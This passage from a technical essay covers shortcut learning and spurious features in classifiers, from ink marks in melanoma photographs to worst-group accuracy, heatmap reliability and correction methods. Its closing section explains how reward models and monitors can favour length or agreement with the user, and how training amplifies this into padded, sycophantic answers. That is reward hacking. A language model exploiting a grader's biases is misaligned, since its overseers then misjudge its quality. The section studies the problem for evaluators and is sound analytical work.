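*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), by Winkler and colleagues, tested how ink markings on skin affected a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 23 melanomas and 107 benign moles with and without ink, then cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

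| Photographs | Melanomas detected | Benign moles called melanoma | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 (16%) | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 (54%) | 0.922 |
| With ink, then cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 (3%) | 0.993 |

Comparing the same moles with and without ink gives strong evidence that the ink caused the 41 extra false alarms. Heatmaps also pointed to the ink. The researchers guessed that melanomas in the training data had ink more often than moles did. The cropped photographs gave better results than even the unmarked ones, so cropping must have helped in some way besides removing the ink, perhaps by making the lesion larger in the picture.

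The AUC fell much less than the false-alarm rate rose. The network still ranked most melanomas above most moles, but ink raised the scores so much that many moles crossed the threshold for a melanoma warning. If every photograph had ink, a higher threshold would prevent many of these false alarms. But in a clinic where only some photographs have ink, no single threshold would suit photographs both with and without it.

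A researcher told Dermatology Times that an algorithm was more likely to call a lesion cancerous if there was a ruler in the picture, because lesions photographed with rulers in the team's dataset were more often malignant. Dermatologists tend to measure the lesions that worry them. People usually tell this story about a classifier that Esteva and colleagues published in 2017, but their paper doesn't mention the problem, and the press reports don't explain how the team detected it or how large the effect was.

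*Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021) tested a related cue by digitally adding scale bars from six sources to photographs of 130 lesions. Without a bar, the network correctly classified 88% of the benign moles as benign. With four of the six bars, that share fell to between 0% and 44%, while the other two made no significant difference to it. If the network had treated any scale bar as a sign of a doctor's concern, all six should have raised its melanoma scores. It seems to have responded to the look of particular bars, perhaps because only some of them had appeared in its training data.

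Branwen doubts that the ink result shows a fault. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that the network may be using purple ink as "a proxy for human concern", which is informative and worth using if it improves diagnosis in real clinics. This also applies to rulers, since dermatologists are unlikely to stop measuring worrying lesions.

In a clinic, a marked mole may really be more likely to be cancer, so it might be sensible for a network to respond to ink. This is a good objection to the usual reading of the experiment by Winkler and colleagues. They marked every lesion, so the ink in their photographs contained no information about which ones were suspicious. Their design showed that the network responded to ink, but it also removed the reason that response might be sensible.

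But a doctor who asks for a second opinion usually wants new information, and a network that relies on the ink partly returns the doctor's own opinion. Suppose 10% of lesions are melanomas, and doctors mark 80% of the melanomas and 20% of the benign moles. A mark then multiplies the odds of melanoma by 4, from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of about 31%. If the skin's appearance triples those odds, the correct probability is 57%, and a network that uses both the ink and the skin will output 57%. But a doctor who treats this as independent evidence and adds their own suspicion will multiply the odds by 4 again and arrive at 84%.

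The value of the ink also depends on the task. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that classifies melanomas by how far they had progressed. Its developers kept photographs with ink, reasoning that it was probably less of a problem because all the lesions required surgery and none was benign. They acknowledged that doctors might have outlined the more suspicious lesions more often. If people used an app to photograph their own moles at home, the photographs would have no doctor's ink, and a network that had learned to rely on it might miss melanomas.

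Branwen suggests a field trial in which several hospitals use the network and follow up every case to find out which lesions were malignant. If the network did much worse than in its original tests, something would be wrong, possibly the ink. The trial would be useful, but accuracy could also fall for other reasons, such as different cameras. Good accuracy wouldn't show that doctors had learned anything new from the network.

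A trial that could settle the question would randomly assign doctors to three groups. One would work without the network, another would see its scores for the whole photographs, and the last would see its scores for photographs cropped to the lesion. The trial would have to follow up lesions that nobody removed, since a melanoma missed by both doctor and network would otherwise count as a correct answer. It would also have to include hospitals that mark and measure lesions differently. Using the ink would be justified if doctors with the whole-photograph scores found more melanomas, or removed fewer harmless moles, than doctors in both other groups, and if this held across the hospitals. The 2019 experiment gives some reason to expect the cropped-photograph scores to work as well, though it included only 23 melanomas.

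### What "spurious" can mean

People who disagree about ink may also mean different things by "spurious". In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. After surveying 200 machine-learning papers and analysing 65 of them closely, Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, concluded that researchers in practice judge correlations by four other standards. The ink mark meets some of these standards and fails others:

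| Standard | A correlation is spurious if | The ink mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causality | changing the feature wouldn't change the outcome | Spurious, since washing off the ink doesn't cure anyone |
| Relevance | the feature has nothing to do with the task | Spurious if the task is to judge the skin, but not if it is to estimate the patient's risk from all the evidence |
| Generalisability | it doesn't hold for new data | Unknown, and it may differ between hospitals |
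| Human-likeness | a person doing the task wouldn't use it | Probably not spurious, since a second dermatologist might also take a colleague's mark seriously |
| Harmfulness | using it hurts people | Spurious if it leads to many needless operations, which only a trial in clinics could show |

Branwen defends the ink on grounds of generalisability, while the critics object to it mostly on grounds of relevance. They could therefore agree on every fact about the network and still disagree about whether it has a fault.

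The standards conflict in other cases too. A program that screens job applications might copy human recruiters, including their prejudices, and so be human-like but harmful. Bell and Wang also discuss programs that detect abusive comments online. Comments that mention minority groups are more often abusive, and this correlation is stable, so it meets the standard of generalisability. But a program that relies on it will also remove harmless comments in which people mention their own identity.

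If a correlation had to hold in every possible situation to count as generalisable, all correlations would be spurious, because one can always imagine a situation in which it fails. Someone therefore has to decide in which situations a correlation needs to hold.

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness "is in the eye of the beholder". The choice of standard is subjective, but whether a feature meets that standard is less so. Once a hospital has specified its patients and the decision it wants help with, a trial can establish whether ink predicts melanoma in those patients and whether doctors make better decisions with the network.

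### Features that mean nothing to people

Human-likeness is the weakest of these standards if the aim is accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed that image classifiers use patterns that people can't see but that do predict the label. An adversarial example is an input with a tiny change, often invisible, that makes a model give the wrong answer. Many researchers had considered these errors a sign that models were fitting noise.

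With two classes labelled +1 and −1, Ilyas and colleagues call a feature f *useful* if it is correlated with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

A useful feature is also *robust* if the correlation stays positive after the most damaging small change to each input. A feature that is useful but not robust predicts well on ordinary pictures, but a slight change to the pixels can reverse the correlation.

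They tested whether such features were enough to train a classifier:

1. They took pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes such as cats, dogs and ships.
2. They chose a random class for each picture and changed the pixels very slightly, so that an existing network assigned the picture to that class.
3. They labelled the picture with the new class. To a person, most of the collection now looked mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled as cats or ships.
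4. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network with normal training. In a stricter version, the researchers always replaced each class with the next one in the list, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong class. The network still classified 43.7% correctly. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of each class.

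Such patterns are spurious if a model is supposed to use the features people use, but not if it only has to predict well on an ordinary held-out test. The experiment doesn't show that they would still work with a different camera or collection, because the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures. The phone cue in the shampoo-bottle photographs was also invisible to people, and it failed once the phones no longer matched the manufacturers. People's inability to understand a feature is therefore a poor reason to reject it, but it makes it harder to judge whether the feature will keep working. It also matters whether anyone has a motive to change the pixels, which is much more likely with a filter for illegal images than with a botanist's plant-identification app.

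### When the label is the proxy

Sometimes the features are reasonable and the problem is the label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. To find the patients with the greatest health needs, the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, since sicker people generally cost more.

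The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers attributed this to worse access to care and to differences in how doctors treated them. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment in the extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

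The researchers estimated that selecting patients by health instead of predicted cost would have raised the share of Black patients above that threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost, the disparity in chronic conditions fell by 84%.

No test against the recorded labels could have exposed this fault, because the program predicted them well. Testing at another hospital might not have helped either, since the same gap between cost and need could exist there. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they had a separate measure of health, a count of chronic conditions. That count came from medical records, so it could miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, but blood tests and blood-pressure readings also indicated that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

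*Prediction Policy Problems* takes the outcome Y as given, and this case shows that the choice of Y needs care. A health system that wants to help the sick but predicts spending is solving a different problem, and a more accurate model would only be better at predicting spending.

### What decides a case

The reason a proxy correlates with the label indicates how long the correlation will last, so it helps to know that reason before using the proxy. Moonlight will keep predicting the tides because the moon drives both, but a scale bar may predict melanoma only until the hospital changes its supplier. How much decline in the proxy's accuracy is tolerable depends on the alternative. In the earlier two-feature calculation, the proxy was the better choice until its accuracy fell below the intended signal's 90%. Anyone who can estimate this threshold for a real model can monitor the proxy's accuracy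 against it.

It also matters whether acting on the prediction changes the outcome. An inspector's visit doesn't change what is already on the shelf that morning, so a forecast is enough to choose which shop to inspect. Admitting a patient does change the outcome, so the hospital needs evidence about what happens to similar patients with and without admission, ideally from a randomised trial. If the model's advice affects the records that later train or test it, accuracy alone can't show whether the advice helps.

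The difference between causes and proxies matters again once people know which feature is used, because they may change it. If an insurer offers a discount for smoke alarms, some customers will install them, and fires will do less damage. But if it discounts red front doors because houses with them had fewer fires in its records, customers will paint their doors without preventing any fires. Kleinberg and colleagues list inspections among their prediction problems, but note that people respond when regulators change how they choose inspection targets. *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* also treats manipulability and fairness as considerations in using predictions for policy.

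A feature can be stable, hard to fake and highly predictive, and still be unlawful to use. Women on average live longer than men and have fewer serious car accidents, so European insurers used to charge them different premiums. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the *Test-Achats* case that insurers had to stop by December 2012, though it didn't dispute the statistics. American employment law gives predictive value more weight. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer couldn't use tests that disproportionately excluded Black applicants unless the tests were related to job performance. Under either approach, deleting the protected characteristic doesn't settle whether a model is lawful, since other features can stand in for it. Obermeyer's case also shows that a label can cause a disparity even when race isn't an input.

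Features that are hard to manipulate can also be unfair. A feature that nobody can change can't be faked, but it also gives honest people no way to improve their scores. Kannan and colleagues objected to Chicago's use of the previous inspector as a predictor for this reason. A shop's record of violations is a better compromise because an honest owner can improve it by following the rules, although owners can sometimes escape it by getting a new licence.

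## How can an evaluator find such a feature, and does removing it help?

Evaluators can't judge whether a cue is acceptable until they know that the model uses it, and they can't learn that from a held-out score. Most other methods work only for a cue that someone already suspects. Methods that can find an unsuspected cue tend to give weaker evidence that the model relies on it, so evaluators usually need both kinds.

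### Testing on another source

The simplest check is to run the model on data from a different source, as Zech and colleagues did with pneumonia. A large fall in accuracy shows that the original score did not reliably predict performance elsewhere, but it does not show why. DeGrave and colleagues needed several further experiments before they could attribute the fall in their COVID-19 detectors' accuracy to shortcuts.

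A steady score doesn't clear the model either, because the cue may work at both hospitals, as a chest drain would.

### Worst-group accuracy

An evaluator who suspects a particular cue can divide the test set by cue and label, then measure the model's accuracy on each part. The lowest of these accuracies is called *worst-group accuracy*, and it often comes from a part where the cue suggests the wrong label.

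The standard example is Waterbirds, the set of bird pictures mentioned earlier. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by placing birds from one collection of photographs on backgrounds from another. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures.

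The researchers trained standard networks on Waterbirds and on two other datasets with a known cue:

| Dataset | Task | Cue | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA (celebrity photographs) | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence imply another? | Words such as "never" | 82.5% | 65.7% |

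Average accuracy hides the problem because the exceptions are rare. In a test set with the same proportions as the training data, about 1.2% of the pictures show waterbirds on land. A model could get every one of them wrong and still score about 98.8% overall.

Checking accuracy on each group in the training data wouldn't have helped, because the networks had memorised the exceptions and so were at least 99.9% accurate even on their worst group.

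Average accuracy can also stay high while worst-group accuracy falls. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, saw this when they trained classifiers on smaller and smaller random samples of Waterbirds. When they tried many ways of picking the most useful 10% of the data, some of the classifiers had similar average accuracy but very different worst-group accuracy.

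To use this measure, an evaluator has to think of the cue and record it for every test example. A low score may also have a cause other than reliance on the cue, since some birds might be harder to see against a forest. And the result applies only to the cue that defines the groups. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compared BERT with RoBERTa, a similar language model with stronger pretraining. RoBERTa did far better on the word-overlap test by McCoy and colleagues (74% against 52%). But on detecting toxic online comments, grouped by which demographic group they mentioned, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was slightly lower than BERT's (56% against 59%).

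### Pictures of the cue without the object

A classifier could recognise every hummingbird and still call an empty bird feeder a hummingbird. An ordinary test won't reveal this if feeders appear only in its pictures of hummingbirds. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, therefore collected real photographs that show a cue without the object. They worked with ImageNet's 1,000 categories:

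1. For each category, they analysed how the training pictures differed from one another in the last internal layer of a network. One pattern of variation among the hummingbird pictures corresponded to bird feeders.
2. For each category, a researcher looked at the ten patterns that seemed most capable of triggering the category on their own. Each came with five training pictures, heatmaps and an artificial image that exaggerated the pattern. This took about 45 seconds per category. After a second person had checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 categories remained.
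3. For 100 of these features, they searched mainly a collection of nine million photographs for strong examples of the cue. They kept 75 photographs per feature in which two people agreed that the cue was present and the object was not.

The resulting dataset is called Spurious ImageNet. To score a model on one category, the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to that category on these photographs and on ordinary test pictures of the object. They report the result as an AUC, which should be close to 1 if the model ignores the cue.

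| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average AUC on Spurious ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network used to find the cues | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet only | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| EVA, pretrained on other large collections | 89.8% | 0.919 |

Pretraining on the larger version of ImageNet probably helped partly because it has separate categories for some of the cues, including bird feeders. But several categories still had a substantial problem.

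These photographs are good evidence that the cue alone can trigger the wrong answer, and they contain no artificial edits that could themselves cause errors. But the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had misclassified. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary picture of a feeder would trigger the wrong answer, and they probably make those four classifiers look worse than they are.

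The standard ImageNet categories also don't include a bird feeder, so "hummingbird" may sometimes be the best answer available. But some of the photographs showed bees on a feeder, and the classifiers still answered "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of the categories.

### Changing the cue and nothing else

A *counterfactual test* changes one feature of an input, keeps the rest, and records whether the prediction changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this when they pasted the copyright tag from the horse photographs onto a photo of a Ferrari. If the edit changes nothing else, a changed prediction is direct evidence that the model responds to that feature.

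Most such tests begin with a cue that a person has noticed. UNMASK, the system that Ravuru and Srivastava built for models that classify text, also automates the search:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as whether the second sentence contains "never".
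2. The system repairs faulty code, merges near-duplicates and runs each pattern on the data. It keeps patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in a second part.
3. It then looks at examples where the cue is present but the true label contradicts it, and counts how often the classifier still gives the answer the cue suggests. Suppose "never" suggests a contradiction. If the classifier wrongly answers "contradiction" for 20% of these examples, against 8% where the cue is absent, the cue goes on to the next step.
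4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the cue without changing the right answer. The line of code checks that the cue has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If either check fails, the first model tries again.
5. The system compares the classifier's probability for the suggested label before and after the edit. It counts the cue as used if the probability falls by more than a set amount on average and the fall is statistically significant.

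The third step isn't conclusive on its own, because examples with "never" may resemble contradictions in other ways. The edits in the fourth step are meant to separate the word from everything that tends to come with it.

On MultiNLI, the system found ten cues, including word overlap, negation and sentence length, which researchers had already found by hand. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Neither model used the cue in which the first sentence contains a word like "always" and the second a word like "never", even though it multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten in the data. A strong correlation in the training data is therefore a reason to test a model for a cue, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

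Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the system on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. It found words that strongly predicted the label, but editing them out had almost no effect on BERT. The researchers had expected this, because the task is about words that express an opinion. However, an edit that replaces one negative word with another leaves the review negative, so BERT could rely heavily on opinion words in general and still pass the test for each one.

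The researchers checked 100 of the edits and found that only 94 had kept the right answer. An edit may also change a sentence's style or length, and the system often removes several cues at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for any one of them. The system also can't find cues that are hard to write as a line of code, such as a writer's general style.

### What heatmaps can show

An *attribution method* scores how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, and people often view the scores as a heatmap. The evaluator doesn't have to guess the cue first, but still has to look at many heatmaps and work out what they have in common.

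Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, automated that step for sound. They planted five cues by choosing training clips in which one sound always came with another: applause with laughter, dogs with a clock, birds with wind, cars with a man talking, and liquids with a woman talking. They tested each classifier on clips with and without the second sound. Four of the five did significantly worse without it, which suggests that they had learned the shortcut. The liquids classifier's score fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The dog classifier did equally well either way.

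To find out which sounds each classifier relied on, the researchers blanked out short pieces of a clip and measured how much the output changed. They kept the most important tenth of each clip and asked six audio-language models to describe it. They then used another language model to find descriptions that recurred across 30 clips, and kept any that at least three of the six models produced.

This identified three of the four learned shortcuts: laughter, a man's voice and speech. For the fourth, wind, it gave only "continuous sound", though someone could work out what that meant by listening to the clips. The evidence that the bird classifier had learned to use wind was also weaker. A classifier trained on clips without wind scored lower on those clips than on windy ones (0.76 against 0.85), so the clips without wind may just have been harder.

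The method raised no false alarm for the dog classifier, which is encouraging but only one case. The researchers also examined five classifiers trained without the planted cues, and none of those cues appeared in the results. However, the clips used for this test apparently didn't contain the planted sounds, so there was nothing to find. The results for one of the five did include "explosion" as a concept for applause, because the audio-language models had misidentified the clapping. An evaluator who didn't know this might have searched the data for explosions.

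#### The watermark experiment

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether heatmaps reflect what an image classifier has learned. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection, with a translucent watermark linked to the label in only one of them. They then trained classifiers on each version and tested them on all three. The figures are AUCs:

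| Training pictures | Tested with watermark linked to label | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The classifiers in the first row did much worse when the watermark no longer predicted the label, which shows that they relied on it. Those in the second row were trained on just as many watermarked images, but those watermarks did not indicate a dog.

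The researchers then compared heatmaps from five attribution methods. For each picture, they divided the average importance of the watermark area by the average importance of the whole picture. The ratio was around 1 for pictures without a watermark and around 2 for pictures with one, regardless of which pictures the classifier was trained on.

They also calculated R², the share of the variation in this ratio that a given factor explains. The presence of a watermark in the picture explained at least 45% of the variation for every method. In a comparison of the first two rows of the table, whether the watermark had been linked to the label in training explained at most 3%. The watermark received the most importance in classifiers trained without any watermarked pictures.

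A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the classifier, produced similar maps. For some methods, the result also depended on how the computer stored the picture. When the researchers represented bright pixels by low numbers instead of high ones, the importance assigned to the watermark in the same picture fell from above average to below average.

A highlighted watermark is therefore weak evidence that a classifier relies on it, since the heatmap would probably look much the same if the classifier didn't. The difference between the classifiers was small but statistically significant, so comparing many heatmaps from two models might reveal reliance. But an evaluator usually has only one model and a few heatmaps.

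The experiment has limits. Processing a watermark that doesn't predict the label may still help a classifier, for example to identify what is underneath it. The researchers also ignored whether each pixel counted for or against an answer, and that information might have distinguished the classifiers better.

This result affects some of the cases described earlier. The methods included the one Lapuschkin and colleagues had used on the horse photographs, with the same settings, but their conclusion still holds because they confirmed it by editing the pictures. Dietterich's account of the insects relies only on a heatmap, which might highlight the sharp edges of bubbles even if the model didn't use the bubbles. But insects have edges too, so edges alone don't easily explain why the heatmap didn't highlight the insects.

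The audio study used a different kind of attribution method, so the watermark result may not apply to it. The researchers could test this by running their method on the classifier trained on applause without laughter, using clips that do contain laughter. If the method still identified "laughter", it would be picking out prominent sounds instead of the ones the classifier relies on.

### Training on the rare groups

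Once evaluators have found a cue, they can try to make the model ignore it. If they know which group each training example belongs to, they can change the goal of training. Instead of the average loss over all examples, Sagawa and colleagues minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss of f_θ on group g)

This method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It did little at first. A large network can memorise every training picture, which leaves almost no loss in any group and therefore no worst group to improve. The researchers had to prevent memorisation, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. These are the results for Waterbirds:

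| Settings | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Preventing memorisation made ordinary training much worse for the rare groups. Ordinary training minimises average loss, and a network that can't fit every picture can keep that average low while getting a few unusual ones wrong.

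Retraining only the last layer takes less computation than retraining the whole network. A network's earlier layers extract features from the input, and its last layer weights them to produce an answer. If the network has learned to recognise both birds and backgrounds but gives backgrounds too much weight, correcting the last layer's weights may be enough. Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Wilson proposed retraining that layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group.

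The two-feature calculation from earlier shows why this can work. The best classifier gave the signal a weight of 2.20 and the proxy a weight of 2.94. In a dataset with equal groups, the proxy is right only half the time, so its best weight is log(0.5/0.5) = 0. The signal is still right 90% of the time, so it keeps its weight of 2.20. The retrained classifier is right 90% of the time everywhere, which is five percentage points worse than before at the original site but 40 points better at the site where the proxy had stopped working.

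Both methods need a group label for each example they use. Ravuru and Srivastava used UNMASK's lines of code to sort the examples automatically. On the toxic comments, retraining BERT's last layer on these groups raised its worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and lowered its average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with groups that people had labelled. On MultiNLI, retraining BERT's last layer reduced ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. A different method, which trains a small model on the cues alone and combines it with the main one, worked better on MultiNLI but worse on the comments.

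Neuhaus and colleagues avoided retraining by subtracting the cue's contribution from the score for its category. For the network they had used to find the cues, this raised the AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The AUC gains for modern networks were much smaller, at most 0.025 in their main comparison.

### Correction with little data

Group DRO and last-layer retraining had done well in studies where even the rare groups had several hundred examples, including work by Izmailov and colleagues in 2022. A hospital studying a rare condition may have far fewer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested several methods with 800 images for training and 200 for validation, which means choosing settings. In most of the datasets, each rare group had eight training images and two validation images.

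Ordinary validation scores were badly misleading. One network was trained to detect cancer on tissue images in which the supplying hospital almost always predicted the diagnosis. It scored 99.0% on the validation images but 55.3% on a test set with groups of equal size.

The next table shows the average of the four groups' accuracies on new images, after correction with the true group labels. In the first four rows, the cue matched the label in 98% of the training images. The last row covers a small medical dataset with a naturally occurring cue and at least 93 training images in each group.

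| Task and cue | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | Counterfactual method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Cancer; hospital's colour tint | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

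Retraining the last layer did little in the first three rows. In most of the datasets, the network had already memorised the 32 images it was retrained on, so it had almost no errors to learn from. The original proposal recommends using images the network hasn't seen, but the researchers had none to spare.

In the counterfactual method, software alters each image until the network changes its answer, and an expert then checks whether the right answer has changed too. If only the cue is different, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label, which gives the rare groups more examples. This method did best in most of the tests, but the researchers replaced the expert with a model trained on data without the spurious link, which gave the method information that the others lacked. It also failed on a second version of the cancer data, where the average stayed at 75.4%.

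With two validation images per rare group, each group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The researchers found that these scores poorly predicted which corrected model would do best on new images. Choosing among many settings this way is risky because one of them may get both images right by luck.

Finding the groups automatically was hard too. The researchers tried sorting heatmaps by similarity, the method that had exposed the aeroplane borders, but it gave no usable labels for four of the nine datasets. On the hair-colour data, it sorted the pictures by background colour instead of gender, and on some of the cancer data it picked out images with a black bar across them. Those may be real faults worth attention, but the researchers were trying to fix different ones.

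### Randomising how the data are collected

It is often better to break the link between the feature and the label before training. Photographing specimens in random order, as Dietterich advises, would do this, as would using each phone equally often for both manufacturers' bottles. In the watermark experiment, the classifiers trained with the watermark on half of each animal's pictures had nearly the same AUC on all three tests, from 0.886 to 0.892.

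They also scored lower than the first group of classifiers when the watermark did predict the label (0.887 against 0.923). The watermark carries extra information in that test, so better training can't make up for ignoring it. The lower score is worth accepting if the link between the watermark and the label may break.

Randomising a feature during data collection can remove correlations that balancing the dataset afterwards leaves in place. If someone discards pictures until half of those in each category have a watermark, the watermarks may still be correlated with something else, such as whether the picture was taken indoors. Assigning watermarks by coin toss removes those correlations too, apart from coincidences in a small sample. But the people collecting the data can randomise only features they control, such as which phone is used, and not features like a patient's age.

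### When removing a feature makes predictions worse

In the two-feature calculation, removing the proxy lowers accuracy at the original site because the signal is sometimes wrong. Khani and Liang (2020) proved in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a spurious feature can increase the error even when the other features determine the answer exactly and the spurious one adds no information.

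In their example, three core features determine the target y, and also the spurious feature s:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃

s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

The only training example has z₁ = 1 and the other two core features at zero, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit it perfectly. The model uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, which standard training tends to find in problems like this.

Without s, the best choice is a weight of 2 on z₁ and zero on the others, for a sum of squares of 4. With s, the model can put a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s. This also gives 2 for the training example, but the sum of squares is only 2. Substituting the formula for s shows what the second model has in effect learned:

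z₁ + s = 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

It has the right weight for z₂, which it never saw vary, and the wrong weight for z₃.

| Test example (z₁, z₂, z₃) | True y | Prediction without s | Prediction with s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Removing s therefore makes predictions worse for cases that differ mainly in z₂ and better for cases that differ mainly in z₃. If the two vary independently around zero, removing s increases the average squared error whenever the variance of z₂ is more than three times that of z₃.

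When a model has more features than training examples, its predictions depend on an assumption about the directions in which the training data did not vary. Without the spurious feature, the assumption is that those directions don't matter for predicting the target. With the feature, the assumption is that the target and the feature are related along those directions as they are in the training data. Removing the feature does harm when the second assumption is closer to the truth for the test cases.

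Khani and Liang also proved that a balanced dataset, in which s and y are independent, doesn't guarantee that removing s will help. Whether removal helps also depends on the core features, in both the training and the test data. The result isn't an argument against randomising, because s in their setting is a fixed function of the core features, unlike a watermark assigned by coin toss.

Removing a spurious feature from a model trained on real data can help some groups and hurt others. Stanford AI Lab describes an experiment in which a small network predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick. The network also received data on whether each person was wearing earrings, which often go with lipstick. Removing the earring data lowered overall accuracy only from 82% to 81%. Accuracy fell for people who wore both lipstick and earrings or neither, but rose substantially for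 people who wore only one. The model that used earrings also lost about 17 points of accuracy when the researchers gave it incorrect earring data.

Removing one cue can also increase a model's reliance on another. In a further experiment on the same photographs, removing hair colour made the model more sensitive to earrings. An evaluator who removes a cue should therefore repeat the tests for the others.

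Khani and Liang found a way to remove a model's reliance on the spurious feature while keeping its accuracy, if there are plenty of unlabelled examples. They use the model with the spurious feature to label these examples, then train a second model without the feature on both the original data and the newly labelled examples. In their experiments, the second model had about the same average accuracy as the first, and changing the spurious feature no longer affected it. But the second model also copies the first model's mistakes. In the linear example, it would learn the correct weight of 2 for z₂ and the wrong weight of −2 for z₃.

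## Do the models that grade and monitor other models use such features?

Developers now use models to grade other models' answers and to watch for bad behaviour, because people can't read everything a language model writes. These graders and monitors are predictive models, so they can learn spurious features. This is a particular problem with graders because developers use their scores to compare versions of a model. If a grader gives long answers higher scores, a developer who keeps the higher-scoring version will tend to keep the wordier one and record the change as an improvement.

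### How a reward model learns

A *reward model* is a model trained on human preferences to score another model's answers. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to give the chosen answer a higher score. The usual method assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer A, and a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

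This formula has no term for accuracy or helpfulness. If people chose the longer answer in 70% of pairs, perhaps because longer answers tend to contain more information, a reward model could predict 70% of their choices just by giving the longer answer an extra 0.85 points. A reward model can also score answers on polite tone or agreement with the user instead of quality.

Developers then train a language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The best solution to this problem is

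new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Consider two equally good answers, one of which gets an extra 0.85 points for padding. If they were equally likely before training, the padded one becomes 2.3 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 4,800 times as likely when β is 0.1. A mild preference in the reward model can therefore become a near-constant habit in the language model. An X-ray doesn't change to suit a pneumonia detector, but these answers do change to suit the grader, much as shopkeepers might change their signs to avoid inspectors.

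### Removing several cues at once

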